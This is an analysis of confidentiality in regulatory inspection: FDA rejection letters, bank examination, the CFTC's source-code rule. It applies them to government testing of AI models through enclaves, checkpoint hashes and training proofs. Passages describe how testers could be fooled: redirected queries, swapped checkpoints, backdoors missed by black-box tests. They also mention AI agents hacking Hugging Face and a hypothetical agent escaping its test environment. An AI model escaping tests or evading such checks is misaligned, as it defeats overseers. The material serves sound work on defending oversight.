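The FDA changed its policy in 2025. It released 200 letters in July and announced in September that it would publish new letters promptly. It also released 89 letters about drugs whose applications were pending or withdrawn. The agency removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but leaves in the company's name. According to PharmaVoice, the letters showed discrepancies between what Corcept Therapeutics had told investors about the rejection of one of its drugs and what the FDA had written.

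In April 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) sets out the petition's arguments. Of 127 letters about unapproved drugs, at least 36 revealed applications that nobody had publicly acknowledged. In four, the FDA had not removed detailed information about clinical problems that competitors could use. The petition argued that publishing a trade secret would be a taking, but did not accuse the FDA of having published one. It asked the FDA to warn companies before publication and let them object, as the agency does when someone requests their documents under FOIA.

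The point about the 36 applications seems the strongest, because FDA regulations forbid the agency to reveal an unapproved application that is not already public. An agency must follow its regulations until it changes them. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, also argued that the releases break the agency's rules, according to RAPS's *Expert*.

The two sides disagree more deeply about whether rivals should learn from a company's failures. The FDA says that publication helps other companies avoid common mistakes. The petition treats this as an admission that competitors will get for free what the applicant paid to find out. Both are right that publication helps competitors. In medicine, it can also spare volunteers from another badly designed trial. If an AI tester explained why a safeguard failed, other developers might avoid the same mistake, but attackers could learn how to defeat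 that safeguard in models already on sale.

The policy has been unstable since the petition. The FDA stopped publishing rejection letters in April, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, asked Congress that month for explicit authority to release them, and left the agency in May. Publication resumed on July 10 with 14 letters, and a spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that more would follow, "appropriately redacted". According to PharmaVoice, most of the 14 concerned product quality or factories, and officials had blacked out whole sections of some.

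The agency also planned to propose a regulation in October that would end the presumption that the existence of an application to sell a drug is confidential, according to *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026). This change would answer the petition's best point, but the FDA would still have to remove trade secrets, because a regulation cannot override section 331(j). On October 2, the agency promised in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026) to be as open as possible about the scientific reasons for its decisions. By November 12, it appeared to have again paused releasing the letters, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

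An AI regulator that plans to publish its findings should have the power to do so written into statute and should give companies notice from the start. It will also need enough staff to redact what it publishes. Life Science Leader reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner who decided against publishing the letters, later said the obstacle was the work of redacting them, not industry's objections. Giving notice adds to that work and gives a company time to sue, but Dickos and Butler point out that it is hard to keep an application's existence secret by filing a public lawsuit. A developer trying to conceal a training run would have the same difficulty.

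### How far the comparison holds

Medicines rules are a good model for handling documents, but they rely on facts about drugs that are often untrue of AI models. By the time a company sells a drug, it has usually disclosed the active ingredient in a patent, and a chemist can buy the drug and analyse it. If the manufacturing process leaks, the patent still keeps copies off the market until it expires. AI developers usually have no patent that would protect them in this way if their weights leaked.

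Companies also follow international guidelines on how to organise a clinical trial report, so reviewers know where to find confidential material and every competitor is familiar with most of the methods. AI evaluations have no comparable format. A new test may itself be a secret, and a chart of its results may reveal something about the training data. Officials would find each redaction harder to judge, at least until testers agree on a standard report.

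Drug files and model weights differ most in what a thief could do with the regulator's copy. A rival that stole a drug's manufacturing process would still need a factory, months of work and a regulator's approval, but someone who stole the finished weights of the model in the running example could run it on rented chips the same day. The FDA's rules on who may read a file give little protection against that kind of theft.

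Many biological medicines come from a cell line, a living culture that a company has developed to produce the drug. A cell line is a closer equivalent to a model checkpoint, because anyone who obtained some of the cells could grow more. Regulators examine records of the cell line and test samples of the finished medicine, but the manufacturer usually keeps the cells in its own freezers, which inspectors can visit.

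## How financial regulators handle examinations and source code

Bank examiners work inside the bank, whereas medicines regulators mostly read files that companies send them. At the largest American banks, examiners from the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, have desks on site all year. They can read loan files, board papers and internal audits, and question employees, without a court order or suspicion of wrongdoing. Banks accept this more easily because the law keeps nearly everything examiners learn secret. When another financial regulator sought access to trading firms' source code, the firms fought the plan and the regulator eventually dropped it.

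### Who owns an examiner's findings

Examination reports and the letters between a bank and its examiners are called confidential supervisory information. They belong to the agency, even when the bank has a copy. According to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026), current rules generally require banks supervised by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to get the agency's approval before disclosing them. A bank therefore can't advertise a good rating or dispute a bad one in public.

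Under a proposed OCC rule, these restrictions would not apply at all to records that a bank makes for its own business, as Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* explains. If AI testing worked this way, a developer could still publish its architecture file or keep it secret, but a government tester would own the test report. The developer could not publish a flattering account of the results, the way drug companies did with the FDA's rejection letters. But OpenAI and Anthropic would also have needed permission to describe the weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI found in 2025.

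Banks find the restrictions inconvenient too. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed letting them share supervisory information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking permission each time, and the OCC proposed the same in August (Simpson Thacher, *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information*, 2026). The OCC's version would require service providers to be based in the United States and sign a confidentiality agreement (Orrick, *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information*, 2026). It would also end heightened secrecy after 25 years (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had argued in January that overbroad secrecy hinders cooperation that would make banks safer, according to Dailey. AI developers would face the same problem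 if a tester found a flaw in a cloud provider's security and the developer needed permission to tell the provider.

### FOIA Exemption 8

FOIA's Exemption 8, which deals with bank supervision, covers anything "contained in or related to" the examination, operating or condition reports that regulators of financial institutions prepare or use. The agency doesn't have to show that the information is commercial, that it came from the bank, or that it would help a competitor. Exemption 8 protects an examiner's own findings, whereas CAISI may struggle to withhold its own test scores under Exemption 4.

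According to the Department of Justice guide, courts have found two purposes in the exemption. The main one is to prevent frank criticism from causing a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. The other is to keep banks cooperating with examiners. Courts have even applied the exemption to banks that had closed.

In 2024, a federal appeals court applied the 2016 foreseeable-harm rule to Exemption 8 in a case about the bank HSBC, which had accepted an independent monitor to avoid prosecution over money laundering and sanctions. The journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed had asked for the monitor's thousand-page report from 2015. In January 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the government withhold the entire report (*Leopold v. DOJ*, 2026).

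Contreras had read a redacted version. He thought further redactions could remove whatever might help criminals, and he doubted that ten-year-old failings would still damage confidence in HSBC. But foreign regulators had expected the whole report to stay secret, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority testified that it might share less in future if any part were released, so the possible harm applied to every page. The requesters have appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026) lists the case as pending.

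The case also shows the limits of the argument that examiners need secrecy to get banks to cooperate. Judge J. Skelly Wright had doubted that argument in 1978, because regulators have a "considerable arsenal of weapons" to compel cooperation. Contreras partly shared this doubt about banks, but thought that individual employees would speak more cautiously if their words might become public.

CAISI has no such powers, and a developer that dislikes its terms can withdraw. The need for cooperation is therefore a better argument for secrecy in voluntary AI testing than in bank supervision. The fear of a run is a weaker argument for secrecy in AI testing, because a sound model keeps working after customers lose confidence in it, while a healthy bank can fail if depositors panic.

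### Privileged documents

A company can normally withhold its lawyers' confidential advice from opponents in court, a right called privilege. It usually loses the privilege if it shows the advice to an outsider, and most federal appeals courts treat a government agency as an outsider.

Congress made an exception for bank supervision. Under section 1828(x) of Title 12 of the United States Code, a bank that gives privileged material to a banking regulator during supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. For example, an examiner can read a memo from the bank's lawyers, but a customer who sues the bank can't demand the memo on the ground that the examiner has seen it.

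No such rule protects AI developers. Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and the developer's lawyers write a memo on what went wrong. That memo might be the most useful document a tester could read. But if the developer gives it to CAISI, people harmed in the incident might be able to obtain it for their lawsuit. A nondisclosure agreement would not reliably prevent this, because it does not bind people who never signed it. A short statute could solve the problem, and those people would lose little, since a well-advised developer would otherwise keep the memo to itself.

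### Banks' own models

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. Examiners seldom rebuild these models. Under guidance from 2011, bank staff who had not built a model checked its theory and data, and compared its predictions with what later happened. Examiners mainly assessed the quality of those checks. This limits how much secret material leaves the bank, but examiners have to notice when the checks are poor.

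The agencies replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the FDIC has said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). An examiner who found a dangerous model would have to rely on the agencies' general power to stop unsafe banking practices. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance therefore offers no method for inspecting the kind of model that frontier developers build.

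### Regulation AT

The closest precedent for government inspection of secret algorithms comes from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures trading. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. By 2016, computers did more than 70 percent of futures trading. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost and regained about 1,000 points within 20 minutes. In 2012, a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

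In November 2015 the CFTC's commissioners unanimously approved a proposal called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Most of it concerned limits and tests for automated trading, but it would also have required firms to keep their source code, with a history of changes, in a "source code repository" that CFTC staff could inspect without a subpoena. If a firm refuses to comply with a subpoena, which is a formal demand for evidence, the agency must ask a federal judge to enforce it.

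Many firms objected to the repository. Some feared that hackers would steal code from government servers, and others argued that inspection without a subpoena would be unconstitutional. The CFTC replied that it had never meant to collect everyone's code routinely. The revised proposal, CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), made several changes:

- Staff could obtain code only by subpoena or by a "special call", and the commissioners themselves had to approve either one.
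- Firms had to keep their code, any records of changes to it and their systems' log files for five years.
- The rules would apply to about 120 larger firms. Some commenters had feared that the first version would force thousands to register.
- Staff could inspect the code at the firm's offices or on computers without a network connection.

Several firms had argued that code alone would not explain a trading problem, so the CFTC asked for log files as well. If an AI developer called its architecture file uninformative, an inspector might similarly ask for the training log, which would show much more about how the model came to behave as it does.

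### The arguments over the special call

The CFTC's chairman, Massad (2016), in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Approval of Supplemental Proposal*, made most of the case for access. Better Markets, an advocacy group, supplied the second step:

1. Farmers, manufacturers and other businesses depend on futures markets, which automated trading can disrupt.
2. Regulators can't reliably work out what an algorithm was designed to do from market data alone, so they sometimes need its code.
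3. The CFTC already reviews valuable secrets of people who trade by hand, including their strategies, without a subpoena.
4. Firms should not escape that supervision because they trade by machine.
5. The commissioners' vote and existing secrecy laws give the code enough protection.

The main reply came from Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*:

1. Source code is private property.
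2. Its owner should be able to challenge the scope, timing and manner of a demand before handing it over.
3. A subpoena gives the owner that chance, but a special call does not.
4. The CFTC can already obtain code by subpoena, and since both procedures need a vote of the commissioners, a special call is no faster.
5. The special call therefore changes only one thing: the owner loses its say.

Giancarlo also warned that the government could not keep the code safe, citing recent breaches at several agencies, including the OCC. He predicted that other regulators at home and abroad would copy the rule, which would undermine American objections to China's demands for source code.

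His fourth step weakens the CFTC's case the most. The CFTC answered that subpoenas are for investigating suspected violations, while its surveillance staff might need to understand a disruption in which nobody had broken the law. That is a reason to want a second procedure, but not to deny firms the right to challenge it before a judge, since the CFTC could have proposed a special call with a right of appeal.

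Still, requiring a subpoena protects a firm less than Giancarlo implied. Federal courts usually enforce an agency's subpoena if the inquiry is lawful and the material is relevant, so few firms could expect to keep their code from the CFTC altogether. A court hearing would be more useful for settling terms, such as whether staff could take a copy.

Massad's argument about equal treatment was strong because regulators already supervised human traders. AI developers have no comparable group of competitors who already open their records to inspectors.

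The CFTC could easily have answered the security objection. Giancarlo wanted the rule to require inspection on the firm's premises or on offline computers, and to promise the return of the code afterwards. The CFTC described the first two measures as options in its explanation of the rule but left them out of the rule. The rule also did not stop surveillance staff from passing code to enforcement lawyers, so firms had reason to worry about how else the agency might use their secrets.

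Another problem was that many trading firms used suppliers' software and had never seen its code. The revised proposal let these firms obtain a certificate from the supplier and check that it was accurate, which Giancarlo called infeasible. A system like the FDA's drug master files would have let suppliers show their code to the regulator alone.

### Withdrawal and replacement

Massad left the CFTC in January 2017, and WatersTechnology's *The Death Knell Sounds for Reg AT's Source-Code Provision* predicted that the source-code rule would not survive. In 2018 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading and investment funds, from demanding source code without a subpoena, but the bill never became law. Bloomberg News' *House Approves Bill That Makes It Harder for SEC to Obtain Trading* quotes Republican analysis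 that the bill would prevent any attempt to copy the CFTC.

The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 by a vote of three to two. It also decided not to pursue other rules that would compel firms to hand over code without a subpoena (*Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020). Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the withdrawn plan "likely unconstitutional", but no court ruled on it. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz, who voted against withdrawal, conceded that parts of the plan "may have been a bridge too far" but thought the rest deserved further work.

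The CFTC replaced it with three principles for exchanges, the companies that run the markets. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The commissioners approved the principles by four votes to one in December 2020, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). Rostin Behnam, who dissented, had complained that the proposed version left key terms undefined and required little that exchanges weren't already doing.

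The CFTC could give up inspecting algorithms partly because every order passes through an exchange, which can block it. Most uses of an AI model have no comparable checkpoint. A cloud provider can cut off a customer, but it can't readily judge each of a model's answers, and a developer may use an unreleased model entirely on its own computers.

Regulation AT is more a warning about procedure than a legal barrier to inspecting source code. The CFTC relied on its general powers over records, while the EU's AI Act expressly allows the Commission to request source code. An American law that expressly allowed such requests would still be easier to defend if it let developers ask a judge to limit a demand and specified where inspectors may read the code and when they must return it.

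### Form PF

Congress took a different approach to hedge funds and other private investment funds. Advisers that manage at least $150 million in such funds must report confidentially to the SEC on Form PF, which covers matters such as a fund's size, borrowing and investments. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put the duty to report and the secrecy rules in the same section of the Investment Advisers Act:

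- FOIA does not apply to the reports at all, whichever federal agency holds them.
- Agencies that receive the reports from the SEC must keep them as confidential as the SEC does.
- Congress can obtain them if it agrees to confidentiality, and a federal court can order their release in a case that the government brings.
- Trading strategies, research methods and software that contains intellectual property get the same protection as facts learned in an examination.

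Form PF's rules would suit a data-mixture table that a developer had to file with CAISI, because they would still apply after CAISI sent the table to another federal agency. They would give less protection to CAISI's own test scores, because they protect what companies report.

The section does not specify how the SEC must store the reports. The proposed SEC Data Protection Act of 2025 would require the agency to set uniform standards for requesting and storing advisers' information and for limiting which staff may see it, according to FindKnowDo's *Lawmakers Propose Bill to Require SEC to Protect Investment Adviser Information*.

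### Silicon Valley Bank and the costs of secrecy

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. In a review that April, the Federal Reserve reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. Examiners had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. When one of its models showed too much risk from rising interest rates, the bank changed the model's assumptions and left the underlying risk largely in place.

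Depositors and investors could not see those findings. In its review of Signature Bank, which failed two days later, the FDIC likewise blamed bad management but admitted that it had been slow to act and short of staff. Secrecy had kept the public from seeing how poorly the banks were supervised, as well as how weak they were.

It's not clear that publishing the findings in 2022 would have saved either bank. It might have forced the managers to act, or it might have started the run a year earlier. But because the findings were secret, the supervisors didn't have to explain, while there was still time, why so many remained unresolved.

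American law partly corrects for this after a bank fails. If the failure causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, the regulator's inspector general must review what went wrong and write a report. The agency must release the report on request and can't use Exemption 8 to remove information about the bank, though it may protect customers' identities. Exemption 8, like FOIA's other exemptions, also lets agencies disclose records voluntarily, and the Federal Reserve published many of its own records on Silicon Valley Bank.

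A similar law for AI could require a public review of what the government's testers knew before a serious incident and what they did about it. Legislators would have to define a serious incident, which is harder than measuring a loss in dollars. A review would also come too late to prevent the first incident. Testers could give earlier warnings without revealing any developer's secrets by publishing, for example, the total number of serious findings that developers have not yet fixed. The Federal Reserve already publishes similar totals for banks.

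### What depends on a licence

A bank needs a charter to operate and deposit insurance to attract most customers. Its regulators can stop it from growing, remove its managers or close it, so it can't realistically turn examiners away. Frontier developers generally don't need a comparable licence, and CAISI and UK AISI test their models only with the developers' consent.

Resident examiners also depend on that permanent legal relationship. An examiner who has spent a year at a bank knows which reports exist and can tell when an answer leaves something out. One who worked inside an AI laboratory could read the data-mixture table as often as necessary without taking a copy. There are few enough frontier developers that a government could post staff at each one, but those staff would learn a great deal that rivals would pay for. For a year after senior bank examiners leave their agency, federal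 law bars them from working for a bank they examined. An AI version of this rule would also need to cover jobs at the company's competitors.

The secrecy rules themselves don't require a licence. Congress could protect privileged documents that developers give to CAISI, or copy Form PF's confidentiality rules, without changing anything else about voluntary testing.

Copying the ban on disclosing an examiner's findings would be riskier. A bank examiner who finds a serious problem can order the bank to fix it without publicity, but CAISI can't order a developer to do anything. If the law also stopped CAISI from publishing its findings, a developer could ignore them without the public knowing.

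## Inspecting a model without taking a copy

Bank examiners can read a loan file at the bank and leave it there. An AI inspector can do the same with a developer's training records, and newer techniques let an inspector test a model without seeing its weights. What can leak later depends largely on what leaves the developer's premises. These methods also differ in how easily a dishonest developer could fool the inspector.

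| Method | What leaves the premises | What the inspector can examine | What can still leak | What the developer could fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions through an interface | The model's answers | How the checkpoint behaves | Facts that an expert can infer from the answers | Which model answers, or single answers |
| Supervised reading on site | Memories and any permitted notes | Architecture file, mixture table, training logs | Short facts, such as the largest proportions | The documents |
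| Tests on the developer's computers | Test results | The checkpoint, including its internal calculations; the file and table | Whatever the results reveal | The file under test, or the results |
| Secure enclave | The output both sides agreed on | The checkpoint; the file and table if a program can check them | Whatever the output reveals, or everything if the chip's protection fails | The files that go in |
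| Government copy | Everything requested | All three items, repeatedly | Everything | The files, before handover |

### Interfaces, reading rooms and the developer's computers

Most outside testers can only send a model questions and read its answers, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access. The weights stay where they are, but some secrets can still leak. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people can use an interface to work out a model's characteristics, extract training data or train an imitation. Black-box tests have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

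An inspector using an interface also can't be sure which model is answering. The developer could redirect the questions to a safer model, or replace a few bad answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated this kind of trick with 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. The simulated developer sometimes reported a classifier's response to a different input. Seeing the classifier's internal calculations helped more in catching this than extra questions or computing power did. Language models are far more complicated, so the experiment is only suggestive.

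Inspectors can usefully read the architecture file and the mixture table on site, but they would learn little from reading the 100 billion numbers in the checkpoint. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, three researchers, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. METR said in a statement reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. That is reassuring, but the same terms would have allowed a much less useful report.

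Anthropic and OpenAI have since discussed hosting evaluators for longer periods. Both publicly promised evaluators editorial independence, but *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Proposed safeguards include having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Another person told Reuters that a company's secrets can overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risk. The proportion of virology papers in the mixture table is an example.

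Tests on the developer's computers can go deeper, because the inspector can run programs that examine the checkpoint's internal calculations. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on their premises, and the European Commission's right of access to weights could work the same way. But the developer controls the computer, so the developer could load the wrong checkpoint or copy the test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that many proposals for confidential testing protect only the developer's secrets and overlook the inspector's.

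### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem in the early 1990s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member state demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. The site might be an innocent chemical plant full of trade secrets. The treaty's annex on verification therefore gives the inspected state a right to "managed access". It may:

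- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment with shrouds and log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, or what those chemicals break down into
- ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only certain inspectors to part of the site

In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It must not use managed access to conceal a violation.

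The limit on sample analysis would transfer best to AI. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether the developer in the running example trained its model on certain papers about dangerous viruses. A program could search the training data for those papers and report only whether it found any. The inspector would get an answer without reading the mixture table. If the developer objected to the search, a rule like the treaty's would require the developer to offer another way to answer the question.

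The comparison has limits. Chemists have an agreed list of chemicals to look for, but no treaty lists forbidden training data, and a model may learn something dangerous from many harmless-looking texts. No member state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so most of what is known about managed access at a suspicious site comes from practice exercises.

### How a test in a secure enclave works

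A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to look into. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a new key each time. It also uses secret numbers stored in it at the factory to sign a short fingerprint of the software the enclave is running. Anyone can check that signature against the manufacturer's certificates. This check, called attestation, lets two parties who distrust each other confirm that the enclave is running the program they agreed on.

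CAISI's research agreement with OpenMined, released on March 27, 2026, covers methods of this kind. The two organizations plan to use PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for joint work on secret data. NIST announced no results, but it expects the research to inform voluntary standards. It gives AI's effect on productivity, not dangerous abilities, as an example of what to measure.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that uses PySyft. If CAISI applied it to the halfway checkpoint, the steps would be:

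1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs them. CAISI prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One of them rents a computer with a secure enclave. Renting it gives that party no special power except to switch it off.
3. Each side asks the chip for its signed fingerprint and checks that the enclave is running the expected software.
4. If necessary, they exchange a fake model and fake questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
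5. Each side sends its real files to the enclave over an encrypted connection. Either may black out parts of its code, if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
6. Each side reviews the other's visible code and approves the test.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the parties agreed should have it, and shuts down.

If everything works, CAISI never receives the weights and the developer never sees the questions. The output still has to be chosen carefully, because although a score reveals little, a program that printed the model's internal calculations could reveal part of the model's design.

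### What the pilots achieved and cost

In 2024, OpenMined tried an early version with UK AISI and Anthropic, using OpenAI's old GPT-2 model and five rows of a biology dataset as public stand-ins for secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds of computing. The researcher running the test could see the model's whole architecture, so a real developer would have revealed one of the three items in the example.

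In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model with unused questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, so the model's answers left the enclave as well as its scores.

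The enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud company and the chip maker not conspiring against the user. In this pilot, Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services verified the chip's signature. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. They also could not replace all of Gemini's private code with open-source functions, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. A government tester could insist on a different cloud company, but the private code would still be a problem.

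Size is another limit. The pilot used one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 GB of memory. The 200 GB of weights in the running example would need at least three such chips, and a trillion-parameter model at least 25. Trask and colleagues describe linking many secure machines as the next step. The 2024 pilot's report warned that the timing of messages between linked chips might reveal facts about a model.

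Computing costs have fallen sharply. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), an enclave without a graphics chip ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter model about 100 times more slowly than an ordinary graphics chip, at 21.7 times the cost. The Gemini pilot's chip adds less than 5 percent to the computing work. Most of the remaining cost is for the time lawyers and engineers spend agreeing on terms and reviewing code.

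Security researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, including reading secrets from side effects such as timing. An inspector could make a false result harder to produce by repeating a test on chips from several manufacturers. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this increases the risk to the weights, because a flaw in any one chip could expose them.

### A digest for every checkpoint

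An enclave can prove which file it tested, but not that the developer supplied the right one. A cryptographic hash function helps by turning a file of any size into a short number called a digest, which is 32 bytes long for the common SHA-256 function. The same file always gives the same digest, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. A developer can therefore use a digest to commit itself to a checkpoint without showing the checkpoint to anyone.

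Suppose the run saves 100 checkpoints and the developer sends CAISI a digest of each as it is saved. CAISI now holds 3,200 bytes. The developer later swaps 10 of the checkpoints to hide the point at which a dangerous ability appeared. An inspector opens 20 of the 100 at random, calculates their digests again and compares them with the deposited ones. The chance of missing all 10 swaps is:

(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (71/81) ≈ 0.095

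The inspector therefore has about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one swapped checkpoint. If the developer had swapped only one, the chance would be 20 percent. These odds require that the developer cannot predict which 20 checkpoints the inspector will select, because it could then leave those unaltered.

An inspector who only wants to compare digests has little reason to sample. At 2 GB a second, a computer takes about 12 minutes to calculate the digest of a 1.4 TB checkpoint and less than 20 hours for all 100. Sampling makes more sense when each check requires a lot of computing, as a full set of safety tests does. In either case the inspector needs a trustworthy computer, because a dishonest developer's machine could simply display the expected digest. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave calculate the digest of the model it tests and publish it with the result, so that later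 users can check that they are dealing with the same model.

The mixture table needs an extra precaution because it is short enough to guess. Suppose a rival obtains the table's digest, guesses the table's layout and ten sources, and assumes the developer set each proportion in steps of 5 percent. Only about 10 million tables would fit, and a laptop could calculate all their digests in about a minute and find the match. To prevent this, the developer adds a salt, a long random number, to the table before hashing it. The rival would then have to guess the salt too, which is infeasible. The developer keeps the salt secret and gives it only to the inspector, when showing them the table. A short architecture file needs the same protection, but a checkpoint is too long and unpredictable to guess.

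CAISI should also keep the list of digests confidential, because its length and dates would reveal the run's progress.

### Proving how a checkpoint was trained

A matching digest shows only that the file has not changed since the developer deposited the digest. The developer could train on forbidden data and deposit an accurate digest of every checkpoint. It could also deposit digests from a harmless run that it carried out for show.

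*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure for convincing an outsider that particular data produced a model's weights. One of its methods relies on models' tendency to fit text unusually well for a while after training on it. If a checkpoint does not show this effect on the text it was supposedly just trained on, the developer's account is suspect. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that developers save their code, the sequence of training data and regular snapshots of the weights. A cluster of computers with no outside connection and no permanent storage could then check those records confidentially.

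Another approach is to repeat small parts of the run. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer commits to its checkpoints with hashes. The checker then chooses segments of the run using random numbers that did not exist when the developer made that commitment. For each segment, the checker loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the training steps on the declared data, and measures how close the result comes to the committed one. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers slightly differently, but training on other data produces a larger difference. This check needs the full 1.4 TB training state and the data, so a developer would want it done on its premises or in an enclave.

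*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the work by recording a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeating only about 1 percent of the updates. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, the system caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or replace enough data to corrupt a model. It slowed training by up to 19 percent, which would add up to 19 days to a 100-day run, and a frontier developer would probably resist that delay. The fast version also depends on the developer being unable to tamper with a disguised program on its own computers, which is a strong assumption about a company with hundreds of skilled engineers.

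A zero-knowledge proof would reveal even less, because it proves a statement mathematically without revealing anything else. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights were trained on that data. Auditors can then ask questions about both. For example, an inspector could learn whether virology made up less than 1 percent of the data without seeing the proportions of other subjects.

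These proofs are still too slow for frontier training. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, one ten-thousandth the size of the model in the example. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids the problem by proving only how well a checkpoint performs on test material that an auditor selects after the developer has committed to the weights. Producing the proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking it took less than half a second. Such a proof would stop a developer from reporting a false score but would not show what the model was trained on.

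None of these methods can show that a developer has declared every training run. It could prove everything about one model while training another, undeclared, in a different data centre.

### What an agency gives up by holding nothing

If CAISI never takes a copy of the checkpoint, a thief can't steal the weights from its servers. A journalist can't get them through FOIA either, because the weights are not agency records. CAISI's scores, memos and list of digests would be agency records, and a court or congressional committee could still demand the checkpoint from the developer.

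Government also finds it harder to reuse a secret if it keeps no copy of what it inspects. This matters more when the testers' independence is in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at a Commerce Department centre it calls CAISSI, apparently CAISI under a new name, have been reporting informally to a White House office. A developer that trusts the testers might still worry about who could direct them in future.

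An agency that doesn't keep a copy of the model needs the developer's help to check its work later. Suppose CAISI tests the halfway checkpoint in 2027 and finds nothing wrong. In 2028, researchers discover a better way to draw dangerous knowledge out of models, and CAISI wants to repeat the test. It can't if the developer has deleted the checkpoint, or if the developer is now in a dispute with the government and refuses to cooperate, since CAISI's testing is voluntary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes this as the typical position of an outside regulator after an incident, when the regulator can see how the model behaves but needs the help of whoever holds the model to see more.

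Developers can reasonably reply that an inspector can usually come back and ask again, but a company can never recover leaked weights. They can also argue that a government collection of models might attract spies.

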